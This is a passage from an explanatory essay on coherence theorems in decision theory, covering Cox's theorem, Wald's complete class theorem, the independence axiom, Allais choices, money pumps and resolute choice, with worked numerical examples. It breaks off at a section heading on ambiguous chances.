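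But the harm and the assumptions are different. The farmer who values money more in a drought was a problem for the betting argument because her prices didn't match her beliefs. Her prices don't matter to the accuracy argument, which applies directly to her credences. It could also apply to someone who has incoherent credences but sets coherent prices. The philosopher Alexander Pruss considers a person who derives prices from incoherent credences using a formula that avoids all Dutch books. He argues that this person has plausible replies to the accuracy arguments too, so it isn't obvious that the accuracy arguments succeed where the betting argument fails.

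Some problems with the betting arguments also apply here. Someone who is 90% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem has a squared error of 0.01 in every logically possible circumstance, and could have had an error of 0 by being certain of it. This criticism of their beliefs is no stronger than the criticism that they would accept a sure loss.

The credences that dominate an agent's own can also conflict with its evidence. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails knows that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. The obvious correction is to reduce its credence in tails to 0.4. Its score is then 0.32 if the coin lands heads but 0.72 if it lands tails, which is worse than the original 0.45. The credences that score better either way, 0.45 and 0.55, conflict with what the agent knows about the coin. So the theorem gives the agent a reason to think that something is wrong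 with its credences, but not a reason to switch to the ones that dominate them.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox published a result in 1946 that uses neither bets nor scores. It starts with an agent that assigns a plausibility to each proposition A given each possible proposition B, and it assumes that:

- Each plausibility is a real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" given B depends only on the plausibility of A given B.
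- The plausibility of "A and C" given B depends only on the plausibility of A given B and the plausibility of C given "A and B".
- The functions that describe these two dependencies are smooth enough to differentiate twice.

Cox concluded that some continuous, one-to-one rescaling turns all the plausibilities into probabilities. For example, dividing odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so odds of 3 to 1 become 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

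The central step is that different routes to a conclusion have to agree. Suppose a visitor comes from Europe. Let x be the plausibility that he comes from the Latin Quarter given that he comes from Paris, y that he comes from Paris given France, and z that he comes from France given Europe. Write F for the function that combines two plausibilities. To find how plausible it is that he comes from the Latin Quarter, you can combine y and z first, or x and y first. The answers should match:

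F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Averaging fails this test. With plausibilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, combining the last two first gives 0.6, while combining the first two first gives 0.5. Multiplication passes, and Cox showed that any sufficiently smooth F that passes for all numbers becomes multiplication when the plausibilities are suitably rescaled.

Smoothness matters because taking the smaller of two numbers also passes the test. Applying this minimum rule to a number and itself always returns that number. Multiplying a probability by itself does so only for 0 and 1, so no rescaling turns one rule into the other. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade used the minimum rule in 1990 to construct plausibilities that meet the other assumptions but aren't probabilities on any scale. Cox's smoothness assumption excludes the rule because it has a kink where the two numbers are equal.

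### Halpern's counterexample

The two routes have to agree only for plausibilities the agent actually assigns in such a chain. With finitely many possibilities, most combinations of numbers never occur. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern used this fact in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) to build plausibilities that have a very smooth F but can't be turned into probabilities.

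His example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight, and plausibilities are ratios of weights, with one small exception. Within the first group, for instance, the first possibility has a plausibility of 3/5 given the first two, and the first two have a plausibility of 5/11 given all three. The first therefore has a plausibility of 3/11 given all three. Each group fixes one value of F:

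| Relative weights in the group | Value of F |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = slightly less than 3/19 |

The exception is in the last row, where Halpern moves a tiny amount of plausibility from the first possibility to the second, but only when all three are still open. As a result, the value of combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 depends on which pair is combined first. Starting with the last two gives F(3/5, 5/19), which is slightly less than 3/19. Starting with the first two gives F(3/11, 11/19), which is exactly 3/19. So F can't be multiplication on another scale.

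The agent never encounters a conflict, because no single chain of propositions has these three plausibilities in a row. Halpern gives the groups vastly different overall weights so that comparisons between groups don't create such a chain.

### Repairs to the theorem

In 1994 the mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof by also assuming that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of propositions has plausibilities as close to them as you like. This assumption closes the gap but requires infinitely many possibilities.

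In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern considers ways to apply the theorem to finite cases. One is to suppose that the agent could also assign plausibilities to irrelevant events, such as long series of coin tosses, without breaking the other assumptions. Another is to require the same combining functions in every subject the agent might think about, so that a chain missing from one subject appears in another. The second approach seems the most natural if F is a general rule of reasoning rather than a summary of one set of opinions. Both still exclude an agent that recognises only a few grades of belief, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

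One could also assume directly that the two routes agree for all numbers, including those that never arise. Halpern first thought that Cox had overlooked this assumption, but later accepted Paul Snow's correction that Cox had made it explicitly. Halpern doubts that the assumption helps much, since it is hard to say why an agent should care how F treats numbers the agent never uses. The proof also needs an equation for the plausibility of negations to hold for all numbers, and that equation is less natural. Halpern concludes that this argument for probability is weaker than its admirers thought, but not that we should abandon probability.

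Every version of Cox's theorem also assumes that a single number can measure each plausibility, which makes any two propositions comparable. Walley's agent has separate buying and selling prices, so it doesn't satisfy this assumption, and the theorem gives it no reason to change. The basic accuracy argument makes a similar assumption about credences, and Joyce calls that assumption a "useful fiction".

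### A theorem without a penalty

Cox's theorem, like a representation theorem, doesn't show any loss an agent suffers by violating the theorem's assumptions. Arbital puts it in the same class as representation theorems, so it counts as a coherence theorem only in a wide sense.

Even credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails can satisfy those assumptions. Raising both numbers to the power 1.616 turns them into about 0.44 and 0.56, which add up to 1. If the same rescaling turns the agent's other numbers into probabilities, then the original numbers are probabilities on an unusual scale, and Cox's theorem gives no reason to object to them. They are a problem only if the agent uses them as betting prices, or if we score them as estimates of whether each proposition is true.

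## Dominated policies and Bayesian decisions

Wald's complete class theorem shows that an inconsistent agent does worse than it could, even if nobody exploits it. The theorem concerns an agent that must act on imperfect evidence. Unless the agent acts as though it had started with probabilities and revised them by Bayes's rule, some other policy for using the same evidence would do better, whatever the world is like. You can show the agent its mistake by offering it that policy, without taking its money. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, calls this "the real argument" for expected utility, but admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, prefers it to bets and money pumps because it is about the decision the agent actually faces.

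### Policies and their risks

A state is a way the world might be, such as a rainy day or a dry one. The agent doesn't know the state, but it gets an observation, such as a weather forecast, and it knows how likely each observation is in each state. A policy says what to do after each possible observation. The loss is a number for how bad it is to take a given action in a given state. A policy's risk in a state is its expected loss there:

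risk = the sum, over all observations, of (the chance of the observation in that state) × (the loss from what the policy then does).

A policy therefore has a separate risk for each state, and so far nothing combines these into one score.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1, getting wet costs 4, and the forecast is right 80% of the time, both on rainy days and on dry ones. Someone who carries the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain has a risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 if it rains. If it stays dry, she carries the umbrella for nothing one time in five, so her risk is 0.2. There are four policies that don't involve chance:

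| Policy | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 |
| Never carry | 4 | 0 |
| Follow the forecast | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Following the forecast strictly dominates doing the opposite. None of the first three policies dominates another. (Statisticians call undominated policies "admissible".)

The agent has a prior probability q of rain, meaning its probability before it hears the forecast. The expected losses are 1 for always carrying, 4q for never carrying, 0.2 + 1.4q for following the forecast and 0.8 + 2.6q for doing the opposite. Doing the opposite is never best. Never carrying is best if q is below 1/13, following the forecast is best if q is between 1/13 and 4/7, and always carrying is best if q is above 4/7.

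### Where Bayes's rule comes in

Choosing a whole policy in advance is equivalent to learning from evidence. Suppose q is 0.3. The chance that rain is forecast and it rains is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that rain is forecast and it stays dry is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Forecasts of rain therefore add 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 to the expected loss if the agent responds by carrying the umbrella, and 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 if it doesn't. Forecasts of a dry day add 0.62 if it carries the umbrella and 0.24 if it doesn't.

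The agent's choice after one forecast doesn't affect the pair of numbers for the other, so it can minimise each separately. It carries the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaves it at home otherwise. By Bayes's rule, the probability of rain after a forecast of rain is 63% (0.24/0.38). The agent would have made the same choice if it had waited for the forecast, revised its probability to 63%, and compared the two actions.

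This also explains the limits of 1/13 and 4/7. An umbrella that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4 is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 1/4. A forecast of rain raises a prior of 1/13 to 1/4, and a forecast of a dry day lowers a prior of 4/7 to 1/4.

### The finite theorem

> Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent can choose between policies at random. Then every undominated policy minimises expected loss for at least one prior, and every policy that minimises expected loss for a prior that gives every state positive probability is undominated.

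The second half is quick to prove. If a rival dominated the policy, it would have lower risk in some state and no higher risk in any other. Since that state has positive probability, the rival would also have lower expected loss.

We can prove the first half by plotting each policy's risk in rain against its risk on a dry day. Choosing randomly between two policies, with different probabilities, gives every point on the line segment between them, so the attainable risks form a convex set. If a policy is undominated, no attainable point lies below it and to its left, so the separating hyperplane theorem gives a weight for each state, just as it gave Alice's exchange rates for fruit. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a prior.

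In the umbrella example, the slope of each edge gives the odds of rain at which the policies at its two ends are equally good. Switching from always carrying the umbrella to following the forecast adds 0.6 to the risk in rain and takes 0.8 off the risk on a dry day, which is worthwhile if the odds of rain are below 4 to 3. Switching again, to never carrying it, adds 2.4 and takes off 0.2, which is worthwhile only if the odds are below 1 to 12. Following the forecast is at the corner between these two edges, so it is optimal for any odds from 1 to 12 up to 4 to 3. Someone who tosses a coin whenever the forecast is for a dry day, and otherwise carries the umbrella, has risks of 1.3 in rain and 0.6 on a dry day. That is halfway along the first edge, so this policy is optimal only if the prior probability of rain is 4/7.

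If a policy, such as doing the opposite, doesn't minimise expected loss for any prior, then some undominated policy strictly dominates it. The theorem takes its name from the idea of a complete class, which is a class of policies where every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it. An agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring the policies outside. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the class of all policies that are best for some prior. He found that, under some weak conditions, for every policy outside this class there is one inside it that does at least as well in every state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the smallest complete class in the finite case, which contains exactly the undominated policies.

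### Priors with zeros

Like Robert's zero weights, a prior with zeros can fit a dominated policy. An undominated policy can also fit only priors of this kind. Demski first stated the theorem without allowing for this, and a reader of *Complete Class* replied with a counterexample. Someone announces a probability of heads and is penalized by the squared error. Always announcing 0 is undominated, because any other announcement does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent whose prior gives heads a positive probability would do better to announce that probability, so the policy fits only a prior that gives heads probability 0.

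Demski conceded the point, but suspected that the stronger claim might hold if there were only finitely many actions. It does hold if there are also finitely many states and observations. The set of attainable risks then has finitely many flat sides, so, as with Alice's fruit, one can always find weights that are all positive. For example, if the person can announce only multiples of 10%, announcing 0% is optimal under any prior that gives heads a probability of up to 5%.

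Even with finitely many actions, an undominated policy may be optimal only for a prior that gives some state zero probability. Suppose the umbrella carrier reads a barometer instead of a forecast, and that its readings can favour rain by arbitrarily large ratios, though every reading is possible on a dry day. Never carrying the umbrella is undominated, because every policy that sometimes carries it has a positive risk on dry days. But an agent with even a tiny prior probability of rain would carry it after a sufficiently extreme reading, so never carrying it is optimal only if that prior is zero.

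### Infinite problems

With infinitely many states, an undominated policy may not be optimal under any prior. Duanmu and Roy (2016) discuss the standard example in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. A thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the true temperature could be any number, and the loss is the squared error of the agent's estimate. The policy of reporting the thermometer's reading has a risk of 1 at every temperature, and no other policy dominates it.

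An agent whose prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance K does best to multiply the reading by K/(K + 1), which gives an expected loss of K/(K + 1). If K is 99, it reports 99% of the reading. As K grows, the agent's policy approaches reporting the reading unchanged, but the agent always expects a slightly lower loss than it would get from doing that. No other prior makes reporting the unchanged reading best either. Spreading weight evenly over the whole number line would make it best, but the total weight would be infinite, so the weights wouldn't be probabilities.

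If limits of Bayesian policies also count as Bayesian, the other half of the theorem fails, because some of these limits are dominated. Reporting the thermometer readings as the estimates is one such limit. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that someone who estimates three or more unrelated temperatures from such readings, and wants a low total squared error, can improve on this policy whatever the true temperatures are.

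In some infinite problems, every policy is dominated. In one of Duanmu and Roy's examples, the agent must pick a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses that amount. Whatever number it picks, picking half that number would lose less.

Wald (1950) began his general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* with a list of assumptions about the possible distributions, the losses and the cost of gathering data. The most important kind of assumption is compactness, which roughly means that finitely many representative cases come close to all the others. Duanmu and Roy prove that if the set of states is compact and risks vary continuously from state to state, a policy is best for some prior exactly when no rival beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

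They also do without such conditions by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A policy then avoids being beaten by a fixed margin if and only if its expected loss under some such prior is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) gives a matching result for undominated policies, using a prior that assigns every ordinary state at least an infinitesimal probability. The person who always announces a zero chance of heads fits this description, because if her prior for heads is infinitesimal, 0 is the closest ordinary number she could announce.

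These complications matter more to statisticians than to the case for expected utility. If we round the temperatures and readings and limit their ranges, the finite theorem applies again. The theorem's assumptions are a more serious limitation.

### Numerical losses and known chances

The theorem assumes a numerical loss for every action in every state, so it can show that an agent should weight its losses by probabilities, but not that the agent needs numerical losses. EJT objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem therefore presupposes complete preferences. Demski suggests deriving the numbers by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem separately within each state, though that brings back at least some of their axioms.

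Risk is also an average. On a wet day when the forecast is wrong, a person who does the opposite of what it recommends has her umbrella, while a person who trusts it gets soaked. Doing the opposite is worse in every state only because we average over the forecaster's mistakes. An agent that accepts this averaging already uses expected utility wherever it knows the chances. Wald's theorem adds that the agent must treat states with unknown chances in the same way.

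Demski thinks an argument for using probabilities shouldn't begin by assuming that the agent knows the chance of each observation. He proposes to remove this assumption by making the forecaster's mistakes part of the state. The umbrella problem then has four states, in each of which the forecast is certain:

| Policy | Rain, forecast right | Rain, forecast wrong | Dry, forecast wrong | Dry, forecast right |
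|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never carry | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the forecast | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The theorem still holds, but doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests is now undominated. That policy fits a prior on which rain has a probability of 0.3 and the forecast is wrong 80% of the time. This version assumes less, but it no longer rules out the only policy that the original excluded.

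### Choosing at random

The agent must also be able to mix policies, and must judge a mixture by its average loss. Suppose someone with no forecast can take an umbrella, wear a hood or take nothing. The hood's loss is 2.6 in rain and 0.6 on a dry day. Neither of the other options dominates the hood, but no prior makes it best, because it beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 20% and beats taking nothing only if that chance is above 30%.

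The hood is in the same position as Robert's (4, 4). Tossing a coin to choose between the umbrella and nothing has risks of 2.5 and 0.5, so it dominates the hood. If she won't toss a coin, she can wear the hood even though no prior makes it the best choice.

### Caution without probabilities

The theorem also applies to agents that don't think in probabilities. Wald studied the minimax rule, which selects the policy with the lowest maximum risk. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that someone who takes Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, yet always chooses as if maximising it. He finds that even the minimax rule is consistent with expected utility in this sense. In the umbrella problem, the minimax policy is to always carry the umbrella, which is optimal for any prior probability of rain of at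 least 4/7.

The prior that fits a minimax policy can change with the problem, however. Suppose the same cautious person also has a garden. Watering it costs 1, and leaving it unwatered on a dry day costs 4. If she applies minimax to the garden alone, she always waters it, which fits a prior for rain of at most 3/7. No single prior fits both habits. Together they have a total risk of 2 whether it rains or not, while following the forecast in both decisions has a total risk of 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 in either state. Her two habits are therefore strictly dominated as a pair, although neither is dominated alone. If she applied minimax to both decisions at once, she would follow the forecast in both, which fits an even chance of rain.

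The theorem thus constrains an agent more when it covers more of the agent's decisions together.

### Absurd priors

The prior that fits a policy may also be ridiculous. Someone who lives in a desert and carries an umbrella every day is undominated, because her policy is best if rain has a probability of 0.9. This is still true if she plans for a whole year, because her policy fits a prior on which each day has a 90% chance of rain regardless of the weather on the other days. She can update by Bayes's rule every evening and still be 90% confident of rain tomorrow after 364 dry days.

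If it actually rains on 1% of days, she loses 1 a day when she could lose an average of 0.04 by leaving the umbrella at home. The theorem doesn't rule out her policy, because it compares policies state by state and doesn't use the actual frequency of rain. To criticise her, we would need a further principle about which priors are reasonable, such as one that requires beliefs to respond to frequencies.

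### Probability and the scale of the losses

A prior that looks sensible may still not represent what the agent believes. If both losses on rainy days are doubled, to 2 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for getting wet, every policy's risk in rain doubles too. The policies keep the same order within each state, so the same ones are dominated. Following the forecast fitted priors from 1/13 to 4/7 before the change, but now fits priors from 1/25 to 2/5. A prior of 1/2 therefore no longer fits this policy, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

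Multiplying the losses in one state by any positive number c divides that state's weight, relative to the others, by c. Checking for domination never involves comparing a loss in one state with a loss in another, so we can't use it to determine whether the two are on the same scale. Only the product of a state's probability and its scale affects the choice. The same difficulty arose for betting prices in the example of the farmer who valued a dollar more in a drought. If we know that getting wet is equally bad in every state where it happens, we can fix the scale and find the probabilities. Measuring utility separately in each state, as Demski suggests, doesn't establish this.

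In the discussion under *Complete Class*, he allows that the weights could be a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about each possible world. The post also replaces the states with people. A policy's risk in a state becomes a person's loss under that policy, and a policy is undominated if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. The same proof then gives each person a weight, much as Harsanyi's theorem does.

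Andrew Critch studied a version in which these people also disagree about the facts. Each observation multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given it. Ann and Bob might start with equal weights, with Ann giving an event an 80% chance and Bob giving it 20%. If the event happens, Ann then has four times Bob's influence over what the group does next. The weights change by Bayes's rule, but they measure each person's influence on the decision rather than anyone's confidence that something is true.

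## Independence and choices made in stages

Wald's theorem assumes that every result already has a numerical loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows when an agent's preferences between lotteries can supply such numbers. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, the theorem is:

> An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's.

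The first two conditions are the familiar ones. Stated exactly, the other two are:

- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

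The theorem attaches no loss to breaking any of these conditions.

The independence condition makes the value of a lottery an average of the values of its outcomes. Expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each outcome, so changing what happens on one branch can't affect how the other branches compare. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) compares the condition to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. An agent that meets the other three conditions but not independence can still give every lottery a score, but that score needn't be such an average.

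### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a simplified version, in which a person makes two choices and gets nothing if she doesn't win:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

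Most people choose A the first time and B the second. Let a, b and c be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

b > 0.9c + 0.1a.

Halving both sides and adding 0.5a gives

0.5b + 0.5a > 0.45c + 0.55a.

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B, so she should prefer 2A. No utilities fit the common pattern, no matter how cautious she is or how little she cares about the extra $4 million. Yudkowsky suggests that she ask whether the extra $4 million would improve her life by at least a ninth as much as the first million. If it would, she should choose B both times, and if not, A both times.

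The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin toss, since half of a 90% chance is 45%. The common pattern therefore violates independence, with p equal to ½ and Z equal to winning nothing.

Allais's own lotteries work slightly differently. Imagine drawing one of a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
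| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. The two lotteries in each pair pay the same as each other on the last 89 tickets, and the first eleven tickets offer the same choice in both pairs.

One excuse is that drawing ticket 1 in L2 would be very disappointing, because the chooser could have had a million for certain. In a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that this doesn't help the case against independence. Getting nothing and being disappointed is a different outcome from simply getting nothing, so the preferences don't break the condition. The essay replies that if any awkward choice can be excused this way, independence doesn't rule anything out. Another reader proposed a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never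 learns the result. Thornley didn't know of any such study, but one reader reported that they would still make the Allais choices in that case, which disappointment couldn't explain.

### Paying twice for a switch

Yudkowsky tries to show that the pattern is self-defeating. A switch is set to A, and in a minute someone will toss a coin. On heads, the woman gets nothing, and on tails, she gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

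Before the toss, she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between 1A and 1B, so she pays another cent to move it back.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | $0 | $1 million |
| Moves it, and moves it back on tails | −1¢ | $1 million, less 2¢ |

Leaving the switch alone is better on both results of the coin.

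A naive chooser behaves this way. She plans to pay once and leave the switch at B because she thinks that is best, but she abandons the plan when the coin lands tails. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would change her mind and get nothing for her first cent, so she leaves the switch at A. A resolute chooser pays the first cent and refuses to pay the second, so for one cent she gets the 45% chance of $5 million that she wanted.

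A sophisticated chooser can still lose money if the switch starts at B. Suppose that on tails the seller will offer to move it to A for free, and that before the toss he offers to jam it at B for a cent. She knows that she would accept the free move and end up with 2A. She prefers 2B less a cent to 2A, so she pays him to jam the switch. If she had refused both offers, she would have had 2B and been a cent better off whatever happened.

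| | Starts at A, each move costs 1¢ | Starts at B, jamming costs 1¢ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays for both moves on tails | Pays nothing, moves to A on tails |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing, stays at A | Pays 1¢ to stay at B |
| Resolute | Pays 1¢ to move to B, stays there | Pays nothing, stays at B |

The second set-up is an instance of Gustafsson's money pump for independence, and Hammond used a similar tree in 1988. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never abandon a plan. Thornley pointed out that a sophisticated chooser who settles for a dominated plan still pays for something it could have kept for free, which is enough for a money pump. The essay now accepts this correction in a note, which leaves resolute choice as its main defence.

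### Hammond's argument and three replies

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of example into a general argument for independence. Suppose an agent prefers 1A to 1B:

1. After tails, only 1A and 1B are still possible, and only what is still possible matters. So she would choose 1A.
2. She carries out her plans. So before the toss, her plan must be to take 1A on tails.
3. A choice in stages is worth the same as its one-step equivalent. That plan amounts to 2A, and the alternative amounts to 2B. So she must prefer 2A to 2B.

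The same steps work for any lotteries and any probability, which gives independence.

Someone with the Allais preferences has to give up at least one of these assumptions. A naive chooser doesn't carry out her plans, and a resolute chooser thinks that outcomes which are no longer possible can still matter. A sophisticated chooser carries out every plan she adopts, but she can't adopt the plan she likes best, so she chooses differently in stages than she would in a single step.

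She could also reject only the third assumption. She might value a coin toss that gives her a sure million if she wins more than a single draw with a 50% chance of a million, and then she would never touch the switch. But both offer the same prizes with the same chances, so she would need some reason to care about the extra stage.

Mark Machina, another economist, replied in 1989 that the first assumption begs the question. If an agent cares about how the branches of a gamble combine, she has no reason to stop caring once the coin has landed. She really did risk getting nothing, and that risk can still affect what she wants. Gustafsson objects that Machina shows only that the value of an option can depend on earlier choices, not that it can depend on what the agent could have chosen but didn't. His objection seems to answer only part of Machina's point, because the woman at the switch has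 run a risk rather than rejected an option.

McClennen's resolute chooser gives up the same assumption by carrying out her plan without reconsidering it. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this with keeping any commitment that was worth making but has since become burdensome.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends the Allais preferences themselves and also appeals to resolute choice. In her theory, you start with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome. For each better outcome, you add the extra utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the weight is the square of the probability. The four lotteries are then worth:

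- L1: 1
- L2: 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901
- L3: 0.11² = 0.0121
- L4: 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

So the agent chooses L1 and L4, as many people do. (Squaring doesn't produce the pattern in the simplified version, because it divides the values of both options by four when their chances are halved. A weight with a different shape would.)

Another argument for independence appeals to regret. Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, derives independence from several weaker conditions. The main one is that if M is better than L and N is better than K, a gamble between L and K can't be better than a gamble between M and N at the same odds. Anyone who preferred the first gamble would regret it whatever the outcome, and would pay to undo the choice. Pruss finds the argument fairly convincing but still denies that rationality requires independence. In reply to a reader, he agrees that people who reject expected utility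 can hardly avoid such regrets, and that this might be defensible in some cases, such as one-off gambles with extreme stakes.

### A pump for Allais's own lotteries

Gustafsson also gives a money pump for the original Allais preferences. Suppose the agent gets L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a seller will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, and charge two cents. The agent would accept either exchange.

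But the two exchanges cancel out. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she expects to make whichever exchange the seller offers, her chances are the same, but she will be two cents poorer. So when the seller offers at the start to go away for one cent, she pays him, although she could have refused every offer and kept the cent.

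To compare the two fees, this argument needs only the principle that the same prizes at the same odds are better with a smaller fee. It doesn't need independence. Buchak accepts a stronger principle, so her disagreement with Gustafsson has to be about what the agent will do after the toss.

Neither pump quite establishes the independence condition in the theorem. The pump with the switch works against someone who prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But independence also rules out preferring 1A to 1B while being indifferent between 2A and 2B. Gustafsson handles this case by reducing the million so slightly that she still prefers it to 1B. A 50% chance of the reduced million is worse than 2A, so by transitivity it is also worse than 2B. She now has the strict reversal that the pump requires.

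This method fails if she neither prefers one of 2A and 2B to the other nor is indifferent between them, so Gustafsson has to assume completeness to rule out that case. Without completeness and transitivity, his argument supports only a weaker form of independence, which forbids strict reversals. He notes that this form is too weak to prove the theorem, even with the other three conditions.

### Does the resolute chooser have an answer?

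The resolute chooser still has her 45% chance of $5 million. Gustafsson's objection to the resolute pizza customer applies to her too. After tails, either she refuses the sure million even though she prefers it, or her plan has changed her preference.

She might say that keeping to the plan is still better than never having made it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that once the coin has landed tails, she can only keep to the plan or take a million dollars, and she prefers the million.

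Perhaps adopting the plan makes her unable to move the switch. Gustafsson doubts that plans work this way, since people can usually break a plan they have made. Even if her plan does bind her, binding herself is an extra option that wasn't in the original problem, and the problem could be set up so that this option is too expensive to be worth taking.

The reply in the comments under *On The Independence Axiom* is that her preferences were always about the whole course of events from the start, not the remaining options. After tails she therefore still prefers B, and she neither acts against her preferences nor changes them. This escapes the dilemma only if it is reasonable to care about a branch that didn't happen, and Gustafsson thinks it isn't. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether this is reasonable, and no arrangement of trades can settle that question.

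The essay's example of such an agent comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. This agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. It averages the logarithm of wealth when its bets multiply its wealth, and wealth itself when they add to it. The essay argues that a common component Z can therefore reverse the agent's preference between X and Y by changing which rule applies.

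One commenter pointed out that when bets multiply wealth, an ordinary expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility makes the same choices and satisfies independence. Another argued that no single rule covers a comparison between a multiplying bet and an adding one, so the theory violates completeness rather than independence. A third noted that expected utility maximisers also stick to their plans. To support resolute choice, the essay would need a case where the agent sticks to its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated the remaining options afresh.

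The same reader found a problem with the essay's defence of the Allais choices. The essay argues that someone with a large safety net can afford to take more risk. But people do the opposite in Allais's lotteries, playing safe when the last 89 tickets pay $1 million and taking the risk when those tickets pay nothing.

### A couple who share a decision

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, gives a harder case. A wife and husband are deciding where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and she would like about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already favours him so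 heavily.

Their preference between Atlanta and Boston has reversed because of what might happen on another branch, which breaks independence. To put numbers on it, suppose they maximise the product of their expected utilities, as in Epstein and Segal's example:

| | Wife | Husband | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta for certain | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston for certain | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California for certain | 1 | 10 | 10 |
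| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

If the job falls through, a seller might expect them to pay a cent to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they don't want to switch. They remain "updateless", meaning they follow the policy that was best before they heard the news. In a comment reproduced in *On The Independence Axiom*, he argues that every argument he knows for utility functions assumes instead that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else.

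The couple don't seem foolish, and it would be odd to accuse them of honouring a sunk cost. But the husband who didn't get the job gets nothing from the worlds where he did. He misses out on California and has to live in the city he likes least. As in Diamond's coin toss, whether that is fair depends on whether having had a chance counts as a benefit to someone who lost.

The couple's choice may also depend on how far back they look. Suppose that, a year earlier, the wife had an equally good chance of a job she would have loved, but did not get it. A policy chosen before either chance was settled might favour Boston. To be updateless, the couple need some way to decide which lost chances count, and Harsanyi's point about the lottery of birth suggests that there is no obvious point at which to stop looking back.

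They could instead treat "Atlanta, after he had a good chance at California" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. Their preferences would then satisfy independence, but, as with disappointment, independence would rule out fewer preferences.

### Ambiguous chances

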